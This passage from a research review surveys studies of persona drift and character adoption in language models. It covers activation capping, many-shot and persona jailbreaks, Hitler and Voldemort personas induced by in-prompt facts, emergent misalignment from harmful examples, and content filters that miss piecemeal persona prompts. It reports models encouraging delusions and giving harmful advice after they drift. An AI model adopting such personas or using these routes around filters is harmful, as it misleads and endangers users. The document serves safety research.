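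A model that drifts need not keep drifting further, either. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that drift levelled off in both rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. They model drift as a balance between disturbance and recovery. For example, if each turn pushed a model 1 unit away and it recovered a quarter of its existing distance, its distance would level off at 4, where the push and the recovery are equal.

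### Capping the activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift directly, by changing the activations as the model writes. Ordinary steering acts even where the model is already behaving as the Assistant. Their method, *activation capping*, intervenes only when the projection onto the Assistant Axis falls below a threshold:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h · v is the projection and τ is the threshold. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ.

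Suppose each token is represented by two numbers, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. A token at (4, 7) has a projection of 8, so the cap doesn't change it. A token at (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is 3 too low, so the formula adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and moves it to (3.8, 3.4), where the projection is 5. The component at right angles to the axis doesn't change, and hopefully it includes most of what the model needs to answer the question.

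The researchers chose the cap's threshold by comparing several percentiles of the projections from their earlier role-play and default responses. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. This is roughly the default Assistant's average, so the cap must adjust many tokens in ordinary answers too. They applied the cap at every token, across 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona, harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with the cap in place, Qwen kept its hedges and no longer encouraged the user's delusions. Llama, also capped, recognised the suicidal user's distress.

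This is good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour, but it doesn't show when in a response it does so, because capping every token would prevent both a sudden change at token 200 and a bad start that the rest of the response follows from.

### Coding sessions that last for hours

Fifteen turns is short compared with programmers' current sessions with AI agents. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly software work, from users of the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. At chosen points they copied the session so far, told the model to set the coding task aside, asked it one question and discarded the copy. Some questions were about the model itself, such as whether it gets tired of helping with bugs.

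A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like). When asked for its favourite programming language, for example, a model scores 3 for saying it has no personal preferences and 0 for choosing Python because "the feedback loop is instant". Ding and colleagues define the drift gap as the average score after meaningless filler minus the average after a real session of the same length. A positive gap means the real session moved the model away from its default manner.

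Twenty-three models read one session of 1,242 user turns. Their gaps on five questions about coding and the model itself ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +1.00 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, though Kimi's figure comes from only one point in the session. Among models tested at all 12 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B had the largest gap, +0.83. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither reasoning training nor the company that made a model predicted its gap. Because a Claude agent wrote the model's side of the session, the experiment partly measures how readily other models pick up Claude's manner.

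A small gap can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean that the model kept its disclaimers. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the session, so it did keep them. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 and 0.93, and its gap is small because it talked about its preferences in both cases.

Drift, where it occurred, came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step of the session, while Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five steps and 0.68 after twenty-five. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller late in a session than near its start. Shuffled text from real sessions, or text from an unrelated one, moved the model about as far as its own session did. A little real coding dialogue seems to be enough to set a manner of speaking, which later dialogue maintains. These results are hard to reconcile with a character that develops through hours of shared work.

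That would also explain why compaction makes so little difference. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can read, the software replaces much of it with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average, even though much of the old text was gone. In the session that Ding and colleagues studied most closely, compaction increased the drift about as often as it reduced it.

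A short reminder worked much better. A few scripted messages, about 78 tokens long, told the model that it was an AI assistant and demonstrated a terse answer. The reminder raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and with Sonnet 4.5 the effect lasted through 20 further turns without weakening. Messages of the same form about converting units raised the Sonnet 5 score to 2.00, so part of the benefit comes from any fresh, orderly exchange. The reminder also tells the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly supplies the answer to a test question about what kind of code it finds most beautiful. A high score after the reminder therefore shows that the model can follow an instruction about how to describe itself, but it is weaker evidence that the model's earlier values or habits have returned.

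It is also unclear whether a model that says it likes Python has become a different character. Scores on questions such as "Who are you?" hardly changed, and answers to factual questions stayed the same. Ding and colleagues say they measure a manner of responding and do not assume that an underlying persona has changed. However, the change went beyond self-description in the older Claude models, which more often broke an instruction to output only one command.

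The size of the effect also depends on the judge. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5 across all sessions, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to +0.17. Differences between models are more robust, and they remain large among recent models. In September 2026, the gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6.

These results and Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models close to the Assistant could both be true. Lu and colleagues read the activations while models answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. A model could give technical help exactly as the Assistant would and still have become more likely to name a favourite language. Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. Its projection recovered, but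 its score fell by 0.24. They steered at only one layer, so this doesn't refute the earlier steering results, but it does mean that checking the projection can't replace checking what the model writes.

### When both speakers are models

In all these conversations, one side was a person with their own purpose, or stood in for one. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate each other without such a person, for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They turned each response into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mainly differences in style and approach. They did not look at activations.

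Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model debate each other. Conversations from different models began much alike, then moved apart until each model's conversations had their own recognisable region. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like because conversations on different topics kept ending there. They found the same pattern when they gave the copies no sides to defend and when they repeated some of the debates. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, while Grok 4.1 stayed combative and seldom agreed.

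When different models are paired, a model's usual end state can shift partway toward its partner's, and some models shift much more than others. On Ko and Geiping's measure, 0 means that a model ended where it does with a copy of itself, and 1 means that it moved all the way to its partner's usual region, measured along the line between the two. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation more. The models moved sideways from that line even more than they moved along it, though some of that may be ordinary variation between responses.

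The best-known case of such a state comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. Ko and Geiping cite a possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly intensified version of what it has just read. This could happen without any momentum in the model. Even if the position of each response depended only on the latest message, that response would become the other copy's next message, so the pair could drift a long way together. If this explanation is right, a plain how-to question from outside should interrupt the drift, much as such questions brought Qwen back from insider trading.

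## How many examples in the prompt does it take to change the character?

The mixture formula doesn't determine how quickly a real model moves from one character to another. This is hard to measure in ordinary conversations because nobody knows how much evidence each message provides. Researchers can instead fill the prompt with worked examples, or shots, in which an assistant answers as some other character would, and vary the number of examples to see when the model starts answering in the same way.

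In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this with five characters that post-training normally suppresses. Three have "dark triad" traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), one is a moral nihilist, and one believes that life has no meaning. For each character, the researchers asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The character would answer "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the rest, so a model could not imitate it just by agreeing with everything.

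Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 of these exchanges, with the character's answers in the assistant's turns, followed by a new statement. The researchers read the probabilities the model gave to the tokens "Yes" and "No", without having it write a response, and recorded the probability of the answer the character would give.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, this probability rose slowly over the first few examples, then quickly, then levelled off close to 100%. Researchers studying many-shot jailbreaks, which consist of a long run of bad examples, had seen the same pattern in 2024. Bigelow and colleagues wanted a formula to predict where the rapid rise begins.

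### From examples to log-odds

They treat the model as dividing its belief between the character c and c′, which stands for any behaviour that doesn't fit c. By Bayes' rule, the odds on c are its starting odds multiplied by how much better c explains the examples than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of c = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(examples | c) / p(examples | c′)]

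Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. In general, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), which follows an S-shaped curve as the log-odds rise from well below zero to well above it.

The starting log-odds are a constant, b, which is negative for a character that post-training has made unlikely. If every example counted equally, the evidence from N examples would be proportional to N. The router example made a similar assumption, since each token tripled the odds on the cynic. Real models seem to gain less from later examples. Earlier studies found that a model's surprise at the nth example, over and above the level at which it finally settles, falls roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Adding this up over N examples gives

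A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A/(1 − α)] × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

where γ is shorthand for A/(1 − α). If α is 0, all the examples count equally. The closer α is to 1, the faster later examples lose their force.

Steering enters the formula in a simple way if the model's belief in c depends on how far its activations lie along one direction. Adding m times a steering vector then moves the log-odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. Steering is therefore equivalent to changing the starting odds, and the whole model is

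log-odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The character becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass 0. Setting the right-hand side to 0 and solving for N gives the crossover:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

As an invented example, let b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples contribute √N. The crossover is where √N = 4, at 16 examples. Steering towards the character with a·m = +1 reduces the contribution required to 3 and the crossover to 9 examples. Steering away with a·m = −1 raises them to 5 and 25.

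| Examples | Probability without steering | Steered towards the character | Steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| 36 | 88% | 95% | 73% |
| 64 | 98% | 99% | 95% |

If further safety training doubled the original deficit to 8, the crossover would rise from 16 examples to 64. So under this model, training that makes a character less likely raises the number of examples needed to produce it, but a long enough prompt can still supply them.

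### How well the formula fits

For each combination of model and character, Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths. They averaged the model's probabilities over 100 randomly chosen prompts for each number of examples, then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for held-out averages and 0.97 for crossover points. Results were similar for two other small models, although the correlation for crossover points was lower for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.91. The formula also fitted the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the characters after only a few examples, probably because it picks up patterns in a prompt more quickly.

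To get these correlations, the researchers held out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted their results from the rest, so the data used to fit the formula still included every number of examples at other strengths. This is good evidence that steering and examples add together in log-odds. It doesn't show that a formula fitted to short prompts can predict the crossover in much longer ones, which is what a developer would most like to know.

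The formula also holds for steering only within limits. Very strong steering moved the answers to 50–50, even after many examples of the character. In another small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. For traits that the models were already likely to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

### Why a steep curve is not a switch within a response

How sudden the change looks depends partly on the scale of the graph. In the table above, the unsteered probability rises from 12% to 88% between 4 and 36 examples. This rise looks like a fairly sharp step when the number of examples is on a logarithmic axis, as is common in this work, but it takes 32 more examples.

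More importantly, each point on the curve comes from a different set of prompts, and the model answers each prompt with a single token, so it can't switch characters partway through a response. The examples also came from existing datasets, not from the model. An ideal mixture doesn't, on average, move towards a character by sampling its own text, but a writer can move it as far as they like with outside text. The crossover therefore measures how much outside evidence a model needs before it changes character, and is weak evidence of how often the model's own text would cause a change.

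As with the drift curves, averaging could hide abrupt changes. At the crossover, half the prompts might have changed the character completely while the other half had no effect. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than individual results. One reason may be the order of the examples. An ideal Bayesian would draw the same conclusion from a set of independent examples in any order. But *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Awada, 2025) discusses how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, often changes its predictions when the order changes. Averaging over many orders brings the predictions closer to the Bayesian ideal. A real conversation has only one order, so even a formula that fit the averages perfectly wouldn't predict which message will change the character.

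In ordinary prose, it isn't clear what counts as one example. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had a model read stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they asked it to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far, from 0 to 10, and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole, the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reversed when he rescued them. The researchers conclude that the Bayesian account can still hold for free text, but that the changes are hard to model directly because the amount of evidence varies so much with the wording.

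Their model was judging a story, not changing its own character. But if the same is true of character, one sentence such as "I was only pretending to help you" could outweigh twenty polite ones, and the number of examples would be the wrong measure for predicting when a response will change character.

### Harmless facts about one person

Bigelow and colleagues took their test statements from the same collections as their examples, so a model might learn how to fill in one questionnaire without otherwise changing. The change counts as a switch of character only if it also appears in answers to questions that the examples don't cover.

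*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his habits and taste in music. Each fact was harmless and didn't identify him by itself, and the examples presented it as a first-person answer. The researchers then asked Llama 3.3 70B five questions about its identity, such as its name and birthplace, and five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question in a separate conversation, 20 times for each number of facts.

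The model claimed to be Hitler in about half of its answers after 6 facts and in nearly all of them after 15, and the increase fits the belief-dynamics formula. A judge model scored how well its answers to five unrelated questions matched good values, and the score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell only from 91 to 74, partly because Hitler's views would have little effect on the answers to many of those questions. GPT-4.1 claimed the identity almost as readily, but its score on the five questions stayed between 70 and 80.

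Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the experiment to nine characters and thirteen models, and found that it took 3 to 10 facts for half of the answers to adopt the character's identity. Models gave almost no harmful answers even when they had fully adopted a harmless character, whereas with harmful characters they expressed the character's views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. Whether a model misbehaves after reading many personal facts therefore depends on whom the facts describe. Content filters flagged only 3% of these prompts, compared with 24% to 33% of equivalent direct instructions, so a filter that checks each fact separately would be of little use.

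The facts must also point to the same person. Sturgeon and colleagues used first-person facts to evoke their historical figures. For controls, they used neutral facts or facts shuffled from other people's lives. Neither control produced the same pattern in the model's activations as a coherent biography, so the prompt's length and format can't explain that pattern.

Some sets of examples produced essentially no change of character when placed in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues tried up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and archaic bird names. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with each of these sets had changed models' behaviour on other subjects. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only bring out a character that the model already knows well, and a list of bird names doesn't suggest a particular character. In the formula, γ would be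 close to zero for such examples, so adding more would have little effect.

*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* suggests, though, that the examples need not describe a person. Its prompts contained nonsensical, innocuous yes-or-no questions with answers. Only the answers varied to match different characters, and the models carried those characters over to questions about safety. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so a model must combine many of them to infer a character. Perhaps the relevant difference from the bird names is that these answers came from particular characters and so carried information about them.

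A model's identity can also change much more than its values. In *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, after 32 examples, but still refused to advise on silencing journalists. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.48 for the depth of its new identity and only 0.09 for the change in its values. With a two-sentence instruction to be Voldemort and answer in character, it scored 0.99 and 0.64. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed character when given the examples. There is therefore no single crossover for the whole character, because a model can pass 50% on questions about its name long before it does so on questions about harm, if it ever does.

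The models often seem to recognise what the examples are for. When a reader tried to reproduce the Hitler experiment with all the facts in a single user message, Llama commented that the user seemed to be assembling somebody's profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing, and that changing a character through examples is "largely role-play". They still regard it as a way of selecting a character, because many models that adopt the character's name also adopt its behaviour. If they are right, the S-shaped curve may partly reflect a model's confidence about which role the user wants.

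### Two characters in one prompt

The belief-dynamics formula gives a prompt a single set of odds, but the same prompt can produce different characters depending on the question. Berczi and colleagues mixed the facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary answers, in which the model said that as an AI it had no birthplace, and put tags around only the Hitler examples. The model claimed to be Hitler almost every time when the final question had the same tags, but stayed closer to the Assistant when it didn't. When they moved the tags to the ordinary answers, the pattern reversed.

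So the number of examples isn't enough to predict the character, even on average. When a prompt has 20 examples of each kind, neither character dominates overall. With everything before the last message unchanged, a small formatting change in that message determines which examples the model follows. In a conversation, this could look like a sudden switch, although the model had been able to answer either way for some time.

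Ordinary answers can also bring a model back, but this is harder if its training favours the other character. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then placed normal Assistant answers in the prompt. After two passes through the training data, these answers restored 68% of the lost score on unrelated questions. After five passes, they restored only 14%. This fits the idea that training changes the starting odds, b, which examples must then overcome. Another result fits less well: in models with only one or two passes of training, the first 4 to 8 normal answers made the Hitler identity more likely. The researchers think the question-and-answer format initially triggered what the model had learned in training, before the content of the answers had much effect.

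### Harmful answers as examples or as documents

A character that gives bad advice about money might make the model give bad advice on other subjects too. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and first observed it in fine-tuned models. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Afonin and colleagues showed that examples in the prompt alone can also cause it. Afonin and colleagues explain it as a conflict between staying safe and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

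Those prompts both exposed the model to harmful text and presented that text as an assistant's earlier answers, with a blank space for the next one. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers, on either risky investments or extreme sports, in two ways. One prompt presented them as examples of an assistant's replies. The other presented the same advice, word for word, as excerpts from documents to consult, and left out the users' questions. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of answers on each subject and asked 64 questions after each set.

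A judge model counted a response as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. After the examples, 31% of responses for finance and 32% for sports were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after the documents. The rate was higher after the examples in all ten sets, on both subjects. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced each response found a similar difference.

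The effect extended beyond related subjects. When the researchers removed every question related to money, physical risk, health, crime or vulnerable people, 35 questions remained, and the gaps were still 27 and 30 points. However, only 21 of those 35 questions showed a higher rate after the finance examples. On a second set of questions, designed to bring out particular traits, the gaps were above 50 points. One of these questions came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini advised cutting off friends and family at home when it had seen the examples, but suggested learning a few phrases and getting to know people when it had seen the documents.

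Liu and colleagues then varied the presentation of one set of financial answers:

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Record of an assistant's past answers | 3.9% |
| Examples with a space for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Record, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
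| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

Harmful text had almost no effect unless the prompt invited the model to continue it. In terms of the mixture, text is evidence about the current speaker only if that speaker might have written it, so a document by someone else is weak evidence of who is answering now. The invitation alone wasn't enough. When the researchers replaced the harmful advice with safe advice of the same length and asked the model to continue in that manner, none of its responses were misaligned.

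The Assistant may simply be following an instruction to imitate bad answers. Liu and colleagues accept that this more ordinary explanation is compatible with their results. It is most plausible for the last two rows of the table, where the instruction is explicit, but a row of examples followed by a blank space is also an implied request. The explanation gets some support from a test in which the researchers added a system message saying that the text was untrusted evidence. The rate fell from between 40% and 56% to zero, although the user's message was unchanged. If the harmful answers had already replaced the Assistant, it would be surprising for one instruction to restore it so completely. But the system message was there from the beginning, so it may have prevented a change of character instead of reversing one.

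A direction in a model's activations can accompany a change in behaviour without controlling it. In gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Liu and colleagues found a direction that distinguished prompts asking the model to continue harmful answers from the other combinations of content and instruction. When they steered the model towards this direction, misaligned responses fell from 20% to 9% instead of rising. Steering away from it reduced them no more clearly than steering along control directions did. Examples and steering may still change the same belief in the yes-or-no experiments.

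Harmful examples also affect some models much more than others. The gap for finance was 11 points in Grok 4.1 and under 1 in Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no misaligned responses in either condition, but Liu and colleagues tested these models with only 32 responses per condition. A model that gave misaligned responses 5% of the time would have about a one in five chance of giving none in 32 independent responses. These results are therefore stronger evidence against an effect as large as Gemini's than against a small one. Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent gap, in some cases even with 128 examples.

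The apparent source of the harmful answers can also matter. Grok gave misaligned responses 35% of the time when harmful financial advice appeared to be its own, but only 1% of the time when the same advice appeared to come from a software tool. Gemini, when instructed to continue, followed the harmful answers about equally often in both cases.

More examples don't always have more effect. With 2 to 8 financial examples, about 40% of Gemini's coherent responses were misaligned, but this fell to 27% with 16 examples and 8% with 64. The belief-dynamics formula can't produce this decline while γ is positive, because each additional example then makes the character more likely. Refusals increased as the prompts grew, so perhaps a long run of reckless answers looks like an attack, which makes a suspicious Assistant more likely. The formula can't represent that possibility separately because it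 groups all the alternatives to one character together. However, Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples at each length, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt might also explain the decline.

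## When a model plays a role, is the Assistant still there?

When Lu and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge and then asked who it was, it introduced itself as "Judge LawBot, an AI designed to emulate the role of a judge". It added that it wasn't a real judge and couldn't give legal advice. Two accounts could explain this mixture. On the *performance* account, the Assistant plays the judge, and its own values still limit what the judge will do. On the *replacement* account, the judge takes the Assistant's place for as long as the role lasts. Shanahan and colleagues' comparison with an improvising actor doesn't decide between them, because it leaves open who the actor is.

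The accounts differ on responses that begin in role and end with a refusal. Suppose a user asks a model to play a smuggler captain, then asks how to get a parcel past customs. The model answers as the captain for four sentences, then says it can't help anyone evade customs. On the performance account, the Assistant was present from the first sentence, and the refusal only makes it visible. If a researcher copied the conversation partway through the captain's lines and asked what to do with a lost wallet, the model would say to return it, perhaps in the captain's voice. On the replacement account, the captain would answer at that point and say to keep the wallet, while the Assistant would answer after the refusal and say to return it, so the response would contain a real switch.

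Most of the evidence comes from whole responses, and it doesn't fully support either account. A model playing an ordinary role seems to keep most of its knowledge and much of its caution, but the role can reverse what the model represents as desirable.

### Roles fade in long conversations

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave seven models eight fictional roles, including a vampire and HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each conversation ran for more than 100 exchanges, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real chats. Each model's longest conversation had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within the model's context window. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character, asking about its favourite book, for instance. In others, the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe.

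The researchers copied each conversation at ten points and asked test questions in the copies. As the conversations grew, the models showed less of the character's knowledge and style and mentioned being an AI more often. This happened faster when users made ordinary requests. The models' scores on a personality questionnaire also moved from the character's towards those of the same model without a role. At the start, models in a role complied with unsafe requests more often than models without one, but this difference shrank too.

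This drift is towards the Assistant, unlike the drift in therapy and philosophy conversations. It fits the performance account, because a performer who tires of a part goes back to being themselves. It also fits a mixture of characters, in which every plain recipe is evidence that the Assistant is speaking. The interviews are harder to explain as a mixture, because the model's own answers should have worked like examples in the prompt and strengthened the role, yet the role still faded. Perhaps each answer was slightly too helpful for the character, and these small errors added up. The early compliance with unsafe requests is evidence against the simplest performance account, in which the Assistant's values should hold from the first exchange.

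### Some traits are harder to play than others

A role can also vary from one task to the next. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open-weight models roles defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. Over five runs, the models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted. The researchers labelled the responses and measured how much the labels varied:

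entropy = −[sum over labels x of P(x) × log P(x)] / log(number of labels)

where P(x) is the share of responses with label x. If a model with a happy role always sounds happy, the entropy is 0. If it sounds sad in one response out of ten, the entropy is 0.47, and if it sounds sad in half of them, 1.

Llama 3.3 70B's average inconsistency score was 0.07 for happiness roles, 0.23 for occupations, 0.27 for personalities and 0.40 for political positions. The political score is high partly because Reusens and colleagues counted neutral responses as inconsistent, and a question about music gives a model little chance to express political views. The differences among personality traits are more informative. Models had difficulty staying antagonistic, careless or neurotic, which the researchers attribute to a bias towards socially desirable answers.

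The same pattern appears when models play villains. Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found that models played characters less faithfully the less moral those characters were. Models often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression, and those with the strongest safety training did particularly badly. An Assistant with scruples might play a villain this way because crude aggression is safer than demonstrating how to manipulate someone. But safety training may also have made models less likely to write manipulative text for any speaker, which could explain the poor acting even if there is no Assistant behind the role.

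### Taking the role away at the moment of choice

A more direct test is to compare the same decision with and without the role. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, did this with 40 short stories and drama scripts that the models didn't know. They stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through and had each of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play all the main characters from there. At each important choice, they removed the character's traits and goals from the prompt, kept its name, location and factual memories, and had the model choose again.

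A judge model placed both actions on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line, for example by force or theft. It also decided which steps the character's description supported, without seeing what the character had done. In role, the models stayed within that range at 80% to 86% of choices, but their actions were already in range about three quarters of the time without the description. The description moved the action to a different step within the range at only 7% to 18% of choices, depending on the model.

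One character, Isolde Varne, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she said so in every interview during the story. But when her description called for force, she backed down, and the model made the same choice when it wasn't given the description. Across all characters, interview scores had little or no correlation with how often the description changed a choice. The model's caution also affected the plots. Only 7 of 240 replayed stories ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas 39 of the 40 originals resolved their central conflict.

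This is the strongest behavioural evidence that a model's own dispositions persist under a role, but one result complicates it. When the description called for crossing a line, the models did so 80% of the time, and without the description they still did so 66% of the time. The Assistant normally crosses such lines far less often. The earlier scenes were still in the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues note that a model can at first use them to work out which character it is playing. The models were therefore already partly in role in the "default" condition, so the comparison probably understates how much the role contributes.

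### Shallow and deep versions of one villain

Examples in the prompt gave GPT-4.1 Lord Voldemort's name but not his willingness to help silence journalists. In *Personascope*, Berczi and colleagues also produced the character in three other ways. Each version called itself Voldemort, but the other three answered the question:

| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Its answer about journalists |
|---|---|
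| 32 examples in the prompt | Refused |
| Fine-tuning, with tags that turn the character on | Use restrictive media laws and national-security charges |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Find something compromising in their past |
| Two-sentence instruction | Turn the public against them |

The researchers also asked the model to step out of any character and say who it was. The performance account predicts that it can, and a model that still claims to be Voldemort gets a higher score for depth. The test is imperfect because a committed performer might treat the request as part of the role-play. One score, for how often Voldemort rationalised in character, also depended on wording, falling from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones.

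In an earlier discussion, Berczi and colleagues use the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a character that a model merely role-plays and one that it has "realized". Their early experiments suggested that characters created by fine-tuning are realized to a greater degree than those created from examples. In the Voldemort results, however, the two-sentence instruction matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, even though an instruction doesn't change the model's weights and no longer applies once the prompt is removed. A high depth score therefore shows that a model is committed to the role, but not that the Assistant is gone.

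Deep adoption need not be harmful either. A short, self-referential prompt brings out a character in GPT-4o that users call Spiral. It scored 0.81 out of 1 for depth, yet it refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 out of 100 on a test of values. The measure of changed values only detects harm, though, so a gentle character with unusual principles would also appear unchanged. Depth also varies greatly between models. Under the Voldemort instruction, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35, mostly because Claude kept speaking as the Assistant.

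### Does Darwin believe in the aether?

What a model treats as true is a better test of how deeply it has adopted a role than the name it gives itself. Sturgeon and colleagues tested models playing historical figures, using false statements that each figure would have believed. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They used a truth probe to place each statement on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. They also challenged the claims and asked questions whose answers depended on them.

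They compared three kinds of training in Llama 3.3 70B. The first fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character as a figure. The second, character training, began with a written account of the figure's voice and worldview and included the model's reflections on itself as that figure. The third trained the model on bad advice, which produced emergent misalignment.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
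|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the last one involves different claims and its shift is only for those denying or endorsing historical atrocities. Still, the model in the first row seems to be performing. Models fine-tuned on in-character answers often withdrew a claim while continuing to speak as the figure, though they defended 65% of the figure's true beliefs. Examples in the prompt, like instructions, had little effect on the probe. Character training went further and began to weaken the Assistant's view of the world. The models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

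Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No", using general questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then calculated

margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

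If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the model represents the wrong answer as more factual than the correct one.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving a couple of examples reversed the margin. The classifier might only have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers added opposite-day conversations to the training data to find a direction that followed the facts even when the instructions reversed the answers. They then replayed a conversation in which the model discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin still reversed for questions about the topic of each conversation. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's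 accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

The two studies agree that general knowledge stays intact both when the model plays a role and when the conversation is strange. They differ on topics where the character has its own opinion. For Darwin, the probe moved only slightly toward his views, whereas for Gemma the order of the answers reversed. This may be partly because some questions were about the speaker. The correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) can change if the speaker is now a conscious character, even though no fact about the world has changed. This explains less of the chakra result, since the model also made claims about the world in that conversation.

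The model's part in the conversation probably matters more. Gemma appeared to argue for these claims over several turns, whereas Darwin's beliefs came from a description, a biography or training. When Lampinen and colleagues put a science-fiction story in the prompt instead, the representations changed much less, even when the story was about a conscious language model. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the margin changed back and forth as it switched sides. A belief would be unlikely to reverse every turn, and the researchers favour role-play as an explanation.

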